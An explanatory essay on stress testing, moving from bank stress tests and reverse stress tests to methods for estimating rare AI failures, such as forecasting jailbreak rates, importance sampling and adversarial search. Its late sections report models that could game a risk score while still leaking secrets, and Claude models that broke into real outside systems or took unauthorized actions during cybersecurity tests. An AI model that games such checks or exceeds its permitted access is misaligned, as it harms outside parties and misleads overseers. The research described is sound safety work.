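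Banks' survival through the pandemic is only weak evidence that stress tests had made them safe. Congress spent trillions of dollars on households and businesses, many borrowers could postpone payments, and the Federal Reserve supported the bond markets. The Fed also kept capital in large banks by stopping them from buying back shares and capping their dividends. Banks entered the pandemic with much more capital than they had before 2008, partly because of the tests, but nobody knows how they would have done without the public support.

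### How accurate the projections are

Individual failures don't show how often stress tests go wrong, because a test that correctly passes a sound bank gets little attention. But before the 2008 crisis, the tests failed almost everywhere. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, knew of no test of a whole financial system that had identified the growing danger. They argue that such tests give poor early warnings but are useful once a crisis has begun, because by then the weak points are visible and banks can't easily dismiss a severe scenario.

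One reason is that banks look healthiest at the end of a boom. Profits are high, few borrowers default and markets are calm, so the test starts from a strong position and uses models that fit calm periods. At that point, a scenario bad enough to cause trouble seems absurd. Before 2007, for example, a common measure of strain in lending between banks usually stayed between 0.10 and 0.15 percentage points. During the crisis it went above 3 points, a figure that few people would have taken seriously if a supervisor had proposed it in 2006.

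Alfaro and Drehmann, in *Macro stress tests and crises*, measured how often a country's past data would have produced a severe enough stress scenario. For each of 43 banking crises in 30 countries, they fitted a simple model of economic growth using only data from before the crisis. They then simulated the worst surprise in that country's record as if it had struck one year before the crisis began, and compared the simulated fall in growth with the real one.

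| Crises | Number | Simulated fall milder than the real one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Beginning in 2007 or 2008 | 11 | 100% |
| After three years of high growth | 29 | 83% |
| After three years of low growth | 14 | 36% |

The last two rows support the view that tests work better when times are already bad. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tests, because the banking crisis itself caused part of the actual fall in growth. But a supervisor who ignores this effect will underestimate the losses. Only slightly more than half of the crises followed weak or unstable growth, so a test that always starts with a recession may have the order of events wrong.

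A more extreme scenario doesn't help if the model treats a new product like an old one. Borio and colleagues show this with asset-backed securities, bonds paid from bundles of loans. Before the crisis, banks often assumed these would behave like company bonds with the same credit rating. In a test starting from February 2007, Borio and colleagues applied the highest default rates recorded for company bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, and a price fall three times as large as in the worst year since 1990. For every rating except the highest, the real losses were still much worse than those in the test.

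Studies that compare projected and realized losses are more encouraging. *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, by Acharya, Engle and Pierret, found that the losses projected in US and European tests were similar to estimates from market prices, and that both were related to the losses that followed. But the required capital was too low because it depended on official risk weights. A bank like Dexia, with many government bonds that had a weight of zero, could have a high capital ratio but little capital for its size. Thomas Philippon and colleagues checked the 2014 European test by working out how much each bank should have lost under the economic conditions that followed. The projections were unbiased on average, but there was some evidence that they understated the risks in countries with weaker banks. Actual conditions were much milder than the test's scenario, so the study is weaker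 evidence of accuracy in a crisis.

Glasserman and Tangirala examined how much the US results changed from year to year. For the 18 banks that took part in every round, projected dollar losses by bank and type of loan had a correlation of 0.96 between 2012 and 2013 and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014. These correlations are high partly because large banks always have larger losses. For loss rates, the correlation between 2013 and 2014 was 0.74, or 0.90 without one extreme value.

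The second scenario in the 2014 test also added very little information. Each scenario specified 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so different types of loans could have responded in very different ways. Yet for a typical bank, the losses in one scenario were almost a straight-line function of those in the other. Bank of America's losses were a little more than 25% worse in the severe scenario across all types of loans.

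The stock market also barely responded to the 2014 results. The correlation between a bank's projected loss rate and its share price movement the next day was 0.12, which is not statistically significant. But with only 17 banks, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to be significant. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner later studied more tests and found that share prices moved unusually far, in either direction, when results came out.

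Predictable results can be correct if banks and scenarios change slowly. Glasserman and Tangirala worry that banks will learn to do well on one particular test and take risks that it doesn't cover.

### Whether to publish the models

Banks have long argued that the Federal Reserve should publish its models in full. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, points out that the test results affect how much banks can lend and that reasonable differences in modeling can change the results significantly. In December 2024, several industry groups sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it had to let the public comment on the models and scenarios.

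Their complaint about volatility has some support. Goldman Sachs's stress capital buffer was 6.2% after the 2024 test and 3.4% after the 2025 test. Such a change is compatible with the high correlations that Glasserman and Tangirala found, because a small change in losses can have a large effect on required capital. If a bank's projected losses rise by a tenth from 9% of its risk-weighted assets, its rank among the banks may not change, but its capital requirement rises by 0.9 percentage points unless its projected income rises too.

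Outsiders can also find mistakes in a published model. Frame and colleagues could test OFHEO's model only because the agency had published every equation, and anyone with good loan data could have done much the same in 2006. Public comment has already led to two provisions in the final US framework, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026).

But OFHEO's test is also the main example of what can go wrong. The law required a test specific enough for anyone with the data to repeat it, so every change to the model required a slow public process and was likely to start a fight with the companies. Frame and colleagues believe this discouraged the agency from updating the model. They add that publishing the test turned it into a compliance exercise and would have let the companies take risks that the model captured poorly. They don't show that the companies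 did this deliberately. Investors' belief that the government would rescue the companies also gave the companies less reason to manage risk carefully.

There is better evidence that banks adjust their own models. Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs, economists at the Federal Reserve, compared the European tests of 2014 and 2016, in which banks ran most of the models. They calculated how much each bank's projected loan losses would have changed under the new scenario if its models had stayed the same. The banks whose projected losses would have risen most also changed their models in ways that reduced those losses most. Some of the changes may have been real improvements, but improvements would not usually be largest at the banks where the new scenario raised projected losses most.

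Banks adjust their portfolios too. Kristle Cortés and colleagues found that US banks that did worse in the stress tests raised interest rates on small business loans and cut back this lending in riskier markets. Supervisors may welcome that if the loans were too risky. But the changes show that banks respond to the tests even when they don't know the exact models. With the full equations, they could work out which risks require no extra capital. An investor under a value at risk limit does something similar by leaving the worst losses uninsured.

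In a theoretical model, Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams show that keeping a stress test secret deters banks from gaming it but can also deter good lending. A bank that isn't sure how the supervisor will treat a loan may not make it. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much the supervisor already knows about the bank.

A supervisor that publishes its models can make them harder to exploit by updating them often and using scenarios that differ in kind as well as in severity. If it announces a scenario and then tests banks on a later balance sheet, the banks can sell the assets that would do badly and buy them back after the test. Using a balance sheet from before the announcement prevents this, though it doesn't stop banks from making lasting changes to suit the published models.

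## Reverse stress tests

In an ordinary stress test, the supervisor chooses the scenario, so a bank can pass and still be exposed to something the supervisor left out. In a reverse stress test, the bank starts with its own failure and works backward to the most plausible events that would cause it. Silicon Valley Bank could have asked what would wipe out its $16 billion of equity. Its long-term bonds were an obvious candidate, even though the supervisors' scenario at the time assumed falling interest rates.

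### The rules

The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's main financial regulator, introduced a reverse stress testing requirement in December 2009 and gave firms 12 months to prepare (Langton, 2009, *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement*). The rule, preserved in the PRA Rulebook's *Reverse stress testing* (2010), requires banks, insurers and large investment firms to test their business plans "to failure". Each firm must identify circumstances that would make its plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk is unacceptably high by the firm's own standards, the firm must reduce it.

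The rule defines failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer do business. This can happen well before the firm runs out of money. A bank that follows the definition has to consider runs, which the Icelandic and European tests left out.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, also called for reverse tests in 2009. In *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026) quote its explanation that these tests "start from a known stress test outcome", such as insolvency. They also cite the Committee's 2018 principles to support examining several scenarios. The European Banking Authority's 2018 guidelines also tell banks to run reverse tests. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which took over UK bank supervision from the FSA in 2013, has kept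 the requirement, as its *Reverse stress testing* (2023) confirms.

### The workshop version

Most firms conduct reverse stress tests mainly through discussion. In *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), the Financial Services Authority expected calculations from large, complex firms but a mostly qualitative exercise from smaller ones. Managers start with many scenarios and narrow them down to the most plausible ones that would cause failure. They can rank these by likelihood without estimating probabilities.

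For example, managers of a small building society might start by supposing that depositors withdraw money faster than the society can sell its loans. They would list possible causes, such as the discovery of a large fraud or a collapse in local house prices. They would then set aside any that the society could survive with its existing emergency plans and look for ways to prevent or withstand the rest.

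The FSA wanted boards to suggest scenarios and challenge the results. It also planned to look for threats common to many firms, such as the failure of a supplier they all used. But it did not use the results to set capital requirements directly or require firms to document the scenarios they had dismissed as too unlikely. A supervisor might therefore never learn that a firm had thought of the right scenario and rejected it.

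### The most likely way to lose a given amount

A bank with a model of its losses can calculate the most likely scenario. Suppose its loss depends on two risk factors, a rise in interest rates and a fall in share prices. Let x₁ and x₂ be the sizes of these moves in standard deviations. The bank loses 1 for each unit of x₁ and 2 for each unit of x₂, so with w = (1, 2) its loss is

w'x = x₁ + 2x₂

Many combinations produce a loss of 7, and the bank wants the most likely one. If the factors follow a bell curve with averages of zero, their covariance matrix Σ (a table of their variances and covariances) determines how likely each combination is. The likelihood falls as x'Σ⁻¹x rises, so the bank has to minimize x'Σ⁻¹x among the combinations that lose L:

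1. At the minimum, Σ⁻¹x must be proportional to w. Otherwise the bank could shift x slightly, keep the same loss and reach a more likely combination. So x = kΣw for some number k.
2. The loss must equal L, so k × w'Σw = L, which gives k = L/(w'Σw).
3. The most likely scenario is therefore

x* = LΣw/(w'Σw)

If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.5, Σw is (1 + 0.5 × 2, 0.5 + 2) = (2, 2.5), and w'Σw is 2 + 2 × 2.5 = 7. For a loss of 7, x* is (2, 2.5). The standard deviation of the loss is √7, or about 2.65, so a loss of 7 is about 2.65 standard deviations above the average. A loss at least that large has a probability of about 0.4%.

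The Mahalanobis distance, √(x'Σ⁻¹x), measures how unusual a scenario is. For a single factor, it is the number of standard deviations from the average.

| Scenario (x₁, x₂) | Loss | Mahalanobis distance | Likelihood compared with x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2.5) | 7 | 2.65 | 1 |
| (0, 3.5) | 7 | 4.04 | about 1 in 106 |
| (7, 0) | 7 | 8.08 | about 1 in 4.6 trillion |

Each factor moves in proportion to its covariance with the total loss, so some factors may move in the bank's favor. *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* (Glasserman, Kang and Kang, 2013) gives the example of a portfolio of five currencies, half of it in British pounds. In the most likely scenario for a loss in the worst 5% of months, the pound falls by 4.4% against the dollar but the yen rises by 1.0%. The portfolio gains from the yen's rise, which is part of the scenario because the yen tended to rise when the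 pound fell sharply. A manager who made every currency fall at once would be testing a less likely combination.

### Heavy tails and scarce data

Market returns usually have heavier tails than a bell curve. Suppose the two factors keep the same variances and correlation but follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is close to what Glasserman and his co-authors found for shares and currencies. The most likely scenario for a loss of 7 is still x* = (2, 2.5), but the chance of losing at least 7 rises from 0.4% to about 0.9%. A bank that prepares only for x* is prepared for a loss of 7, the smallest that would ruin it, but losses of at least 7 now average about 9.3, compared with 7.8 under the bell curve.

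Glasserman and colleagues (2015) estimate the most likely scenario without estimating Σ. They average the factor moves in past periods when the loss was at least L. With heavy tails, this average is more extreme than the most likely scenario, so they multiply it by (ν − 1)/ν, where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. For market data, ν is typically 5 to 7, which gives a multiplier of 0.80 to 0.86.

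The estimate can be very uncertain. In five-factor simulations by Glasserman and colleagues, the 95% confidence regions contained the true answer only 25–31% of the time with ten extreme observations, and 84–89% of the time with 50. The currency example also has five factors, and the worst 5% of its 143 months is only about seven months. They warn against relying on a single scenario, even the most likely one, and suggest combining past extreme moves to generate others.

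The method needs past losses of at least L, so it can't find a disaster in a record without them. *Extreme value techniques for stress scenario selection under elliptical symmetry and beyond* (Zhou and Nolde, 2025) extends it to cases where extreme data are scarce, but this kind of extrapolation can't help with the insurance seller.

### When small moves point the wrong way

The formula also assumes that losses grow in proportion to the factors. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) shows what can happen when this assumption fails. Its method searches for the worst loss within a fixed Mahalanobis distance. For the two-factor bank, the worst loss within a distance of 2.65 would also be at (2, 2.5).

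They applied it to 100 loans in Swiss francs, worth €1 million in total, to borrowers whose income was in euros. The bank expected a profit of about €16,000. In a hand-picked scenario where the economy shrank by 3%, the profit on loans to the riskier of two groups of borrowers was still €15,950. But another scenario at the same distance produced a loss of €98,101, more than the €80,000 of capital that regulators required for the loans. The danger was a sharp rise in the franc, which would leave borrowers owing more euros than they could pay.

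The worst direction for the franc depended on how far the search went.

| Largest distance allowed | Riskier borrowers | Safer borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Franc falls, profit of €15,400 | Franc falls, profit of €14,855 |
| 4 | Franc rises, loss of €26,084 | Franc falls, profit of €13,859 |
| 6 | Franc rises, loss of €136,000 | Franc rises, loss of €135,203 |

A small fall in the franc reduces the euro value of the bank's interest margin, so a formula based on small moves would identify the wrong risk. For the safer borrowers, even a search out to a distance of 4 would miss the disaster. Their loans look better in ordinary conditions but lose almost as much as those of riskier borrowers in the extreme scenario.

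Moving the factors together can also reduce profit by more than the sum of their separate effects. For the riskier borrowers at a distance of 4, that sum is only about two-thirds of the fall in profit.

The distances depend on the model. Breuer and colleagues put the 3% fall in output at 5.42 standard deviations. Under a bell curve, a fall that large would have about a 1 in 30 million chance, but euro-area output fell by more than 4% in 2009, the year the paper appeared.

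### The European Central Bank's 2026 test

In 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk with all 110 banks it supervises directly. Each bank had to design a scenario that would lower its capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points, and about 20% chose a larger fall. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains that in years when a national banking sector in the EU lost capital, the median fall was about 2.25 to 2.5 points. The banks could assume changes in central bank interest rates but no new government support.

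This target is much milder than failure. A bank that started with a ratio of 15% would still have 12%, well above the 4.5% minimum. Hurlin and colleagues propose a way to calculate the most probable geopolitical scenario that would meet the target, but their formula reduces the ratio by 3% of its starting value instead of 3 percentage points. That would lower 15% only to 14.55%, a much smaller loss than the ECB specified.

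The banks' scenarios included wars, energy shortages, sanctions and cyberattacks. About a quarter named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. *Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026) reports that some banks focused mainly on tariffs, and its headline says that the test "failed to see Strait". The ECB points out that it had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to its own business, which need not be the most likely one. That is a reasonable defense of the banks' choices, but it also means that the results reveal little about which crisis was most likely to hurt them.

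Banks also needed shocks of very different sizes to reach the target. The ECB notes that a bank that needs a statistically implausible shock either has little risk or uses a model that responds too weakly to bad conditions. In a few cases, loan losses even fell under stress.

Several banks projected little strain on their funding despite the large loss of capital. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it could lose in a month of stress, and must be at least 100%. The median bank's ratio fell only from 186% to 163% over the year. This is worrying because funding problems helped bring down Dexia and Silicon Valley Bank.

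The ECB found the banks' rescue plans plausible overall but considered some too optimistic for a severe crisis that affects many banks. Of the banks, 40% planned to sell loans or other assets and 22% planned to raise new capital. A plan that would work for one bank could fail if many banks tried it at once. A supervisor can spot this problem by collecting the plans, since it isn't visible in any single plan.

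The results did not change the ECB's guidance on how much extra capital banks should hold, although weaknesses in risk management could still affect a bank's binding requirements.

### Missed risks and convenient scenarios

Reverse stress tests are most useful when a bank has an unusual exposure, since a supervisor writing one scenario for all banks is unlikely to cover it. In Breuer's example, the search found the danger in the franc loans without anyone first suggesting a rise in the franc.

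But a search can only use the factors in its model. If the two-factor bank could also fail from a run by depositors, the formula would still give (2, 2.5). Managers in a workshop can add the run if they think of it. People who search for inputs that make an AI system fail can likewise find only failures within the range they search.

Firms also have a reason to choose implausible scenarios. Under the UK rule, a firm has to act only if it considers the risk of failure unacceptably high. A fund that sells puts could truthfully report that a nuclear war would ruin it, and leave out a 20% fall in the stock market, which would also ruin it and is much more likely. The two-factor bank could likewise report (7, 0), which produces a loss of 7. A supervisor who checked only the size of the loss would miss the problem unless they also looked for a more likely scenario with the same loss.

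Very little evidence shows that reverse stress tests have prevented failures. *Finding Stress Scenarios that Get the Job Done* (Friedman, Huang and Huang, 2010) reports that its search method found scenarios closer to later events than earlier methods did. This suggests that better searches are possible, but it doesn't show that any bank used one to avoid a disaster.

The Co-operative Bank had been subject to the UK rule for about two and a half years when it announced a £1.5 billion capital shortfall in June 2013. Banks rarely publish their reverse tests, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a test missed the danger or managers ignored the result. Successes are also hard to identify, because a bank that sells a risky portfolio after a reverse test might have survived without selling it. Supervisors could learn more by comparing the scenarios that banks submit with the losses they later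 suffer, and the ECB now has scenarios from 110 banks.

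## Estimating AI failures too rare to appear in evaluation

Users give an AI system far more inputs than its developers can test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine a chatbot for which one prompt in a hundred million is likely to result in compliance with a harmful request. A million test prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred. If a million tests produce no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about three in a million, which would mean 30,000 failures in ten billion uses.

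Researchers have tried to learn about failures too rare to appear in evaluation without running billions of tests. They can extrapolate from tests that came close to failing, sample dangerous cases more often than they naturally occur, or search for failures directly.

### Extending a line from the worst test results

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request 999 times and comply once. Someone who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measured the probability p that each test prompt would produce a particular harmful answer. This probability is useful even if no test produced the answer, because it indicates how close each prompt came. They convert it to a score,

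ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Score M test prompts and keep the ten highest scores.
2. Estimate how rare each of these scores is. The i-th highest gets a share of i/(M + 1).
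3. Fit a straight line through the ten points to find a and b.
4. The highest score among n future prompts should be near the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Reversing the first formula turns this score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The worst prompt in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The line through these two points has slope a ≈ −8.0 and intercept b ≈ −22.4.

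| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Chance that it produces the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.07 | 5.4% |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure. But an attacker who found the worst of 100,000 prompts and tried it 50 times would have about a 65% chance of success.

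Jones and his co-authors tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using versions of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In the simpler method, the many harmless prompts determine the shape of the curve, though they may be a poor guide to the worst ones.

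Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. For instance, if 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

The largest forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the tests, so the method's accuracy at billions of prompts is unknown. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source, but real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail.

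### Why the forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models. In one example, the true probability was about 60 times the forecast. The results are not fully independent, since the models come from only two families and were tested on the same kind of prompts, but it is still a serious warning that every forecast underestimated the risk.

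Part of the error in any such forecast comes from which prompts happen to be in the test. This sampling error has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. With ten points and the usual estimates of rarity, it tends to make the forecast too high, so it is unlikely to explain eleven low forecasts.

The forecast can be too high or too low, depending on the shape of the tail. It will be too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line as prompts get rarer. It will also be too low if users send a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the test set lacks. As in the peso problem, this can happen even when the test set is a random sample. Schwarzer and Niekum built this situation into a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while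 a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

A better forecasting formula can't solve this if a model's behavior on common prompts is a poor guide to its behavior on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model to make the forecasts more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fitted the line to the test set, measured how far the highest scores in the deployment set fell from that line, and adjusted the model to reduce the squared error.

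A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In a version of the password game without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main version of the method prevents most of this by using only corrections that would lower a prompt's risk score.

With that restriction, training cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model simply to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterward, cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, the new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, and training the agent simply to score better cut it by a factor of 15. When both forecasts were also corrected afterward, the new method did better, with a factor of 52 compared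 with 26. Because these are squared errors, factors of 14 and 60 mean typical errors shrank about fourfold and eightfold.

The gains on real prompts were smaller. A version of the training meant to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

As with other kinds of training, a model may learn to lower the score without removing the danger. In the password game, the score covers only the first word of the answer, so a model could learn to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 complete answers. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, 170 times after the first word, and the trained model leaked it in none. This is good evidence that late leaks are not common in the trained model, but their rate could still be as high as about 1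 in 2,700. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the leading models.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling is a way to measure a rare failure without waiting for it. A tester draws dangerous inputs much more often than they occur, then gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input x and q(x) is its probability in the test, the weight is p(x)/q(x), and

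failure rate = average over the test of [p(x)/q(x) × (1 if the system fails, otherwise 0)]

Suppose a certain phrase appears in one in ten million prompts, and a chatbot fails on 10% of the prompts that contain it and on no others. Its true failure rate is 1 in 100 million. The tester puts the phrase in half of 1,000 test prompts and sees about 50 failures. The tester then weights each failure by the phrase's normal frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.0000001/0.5, or 0.0000002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0000002/1,000, or 1 in 100 million. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million prompts to produce one failure on average.

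The estimate is correct on average, but any one test can be badly wrong. Suppose a second phrase is as rare as the first and always causes a failure. The true rate is then 11 in 100 million. The tester, who doesn't know about the second phrase, has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing it in the 1,000 prompts. The estimate will almost always be 11 times too low, and very rarely it will be far too high, which keeps the average correct. An insurance seller's returns follow a similar pattern, with small gains in most years and a huge loss in a rare one.

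*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with a form of extrapolation. Wu and Hilton gave random text to three small models and used each method to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful. To check the estimates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in that many runs, so the reference figures for the rarest tokens are rough.

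One importance sampling method changes the odds of each input token separately, according to how strongly it pushes the model toward the target output. The other changes an input one token at a time and can find tokens that produce the target output only in combination. The first, simpler method did better on the smaller models and the second did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

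The extrapolation method works without finding an input that causes the target output. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of these would produce the target. Some combinations may never occur in practice, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. The method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than both importance sampling methods.

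Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for inputs that cause failures may be hopeless. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but one can easily calculate how often that code should appear by treating the output as random.

These experiments vary the input and always take the model's most likely next token. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choices of words lead to a failure. They alter a copy of the model so that it fails much more often, sample answers from the copy, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

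Small changes in the copy can make these weights very unstable. If the copy makes each token in a 100-token answer 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes 1.1^100, or almost 14,000, times as likely. Yang and his co-authors therefore penalize the copy for moving too far from the original and increase the penalty when a few answers start to dominate the estimate.

They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For events between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, in the setting that was easiest to verify, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the work of altering the copy. Once the copy was ready, each estimate needed only 128 answers from the smaller of two models. For the rarest events, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth, so a true rate of 1 in 100 million might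 be estimated as anything from 1 in 6 million to 1 in 1.6 billion. That range is wide, but 128 ordinary answers would provide almost no information about such a rare event.

The two models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The verifiable events were also simple, such as whether certain tokens appear in the answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to harmful answers by steering the model toward them. Yang and colleagues report savings of only 10 to 20 times for an earlier steering method, on harmful answers with probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

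Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing severe failures can also be dangerous. An altered copy that writes offensive words in a laboratory does little harm, but one that can run programs on real computers might do a lot.

### Reaching a failure in stages

Multilevel splitting estimates a rare probability as a product of larger ones. A tester scores 20,000 random inputs by how close they come to failure and keeps the top tenth. She then copies and varies these until she has 20,000 inputs that all score above the cutoff, and keeps the top tenth of those. If the inputs kept at the fifth stage are the ones that fail, the probability that a random input fails is about 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000.

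Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCARCE* that estimating the probability in stages takes about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for an ordinary estimate accurate to about 10%. The difference grows as failures become rarer, because each tenfold drop in probability adds only one stage.

The method needs a score that rises as a model gets closer to failure. Wang and his co-authors build one from a language model's internal activity, using examples of harmful and harmless conversations. They then estimate how often a large population of users would get past the model's safety rules, given the share of users who are trying to. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, their estimates differed from the reference figures by 2.6% on average. The reference figures were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error may be larger. The method also requires labeled examples of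 failure, and it will miss a failure that has no warning signs, just as an insurance seller's good months give no sign of the coming loss.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that the choice of the best method can depend on how researchers score the estimates. Wu and Hilton used a penalty that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

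penalty = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and importance sampling often returns zero when it finds no failing input. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use.

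Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also tested a new version of multilevel splitting that works on the model's internal activity. When both kinds of error counted about equally, the new method beat Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, extrapolation could win because it tends to overestimate. A developer who wants to avoid a catastrophe might reasonably prefer extrapolation, but a method that is useful mainly because it overestimates gives little help in deciding which of two dangers is greater.

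### Searching for failures directly

Testers can also look for a failure without first asking how often it happens. This approach, called adversarial testing, was already well established when *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential version for trained agents. The paper's motivating example is a company that considers one crash bad enough to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. If the company relied on test drives alone, it would have to drive more than 100 million miles to show that its cars are worth using.

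A good agent fails too rarely for a search program to learn what its failures look like. Uesato and his co-authors trained a program on records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. The program predicts how likely the agent is to fail from each starting position, and testers try the positions it rates most dangerous.

| Simulated task | Typical number of random tests to find a failure | With the search |
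|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Standing without falling | 110,000 | 33 |

For the typical agent, the search needed 198 times fewer tests in the driving task and 3,100 times fewer in the standing task. The search works if the finished agent fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures, but it may miss a new way of failing that the agent has learned.

Uesato and colleagues treat finding a failure and estimating its probability as separate problems. Suppose a search takes an hour to find a failing prompt for each of two chatbots. One prompt contains a spelling mistake that appears in 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts. The other contains a string of 40 random characters that nobody would type by accident. The searches look equally successful, but in ordinary use the first chatbot will fail regularly and the second almost never. To estimate the probability of failure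 from a search, testers have to know how likely each input is in ordinary use relative to how likely the search is to try it. Importance sampling uses this ratio as the input's weight. Wu and Hilton point out that any search method can become an importance sampling method if testers can calculate these weights.

The second chatbot may still be dangerous, because someone could post the string online and thousands of people could use it the next day. How often a failure occurs depends on the population of inputs, so its frequency can change when that population changes.

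Real incidents are just as hard to turn into a rate. In 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 141,000 relevant transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

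The first scan implies one incident in 47,000 transcripts, and the second implies one in 120 million. Most of the additional transcripts came from situations with little opportunity to break into anything, so they lower the measured rate without making the failure less likely where it can happen. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

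### Judging a whole system before release

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before they can reliably estimate the rate of every possible catastrophe. Some therefore write an argument that the overall risk is low and let outsiders criticize it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that Anthropic's models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that their known misalignment should do little harm, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit any damage.

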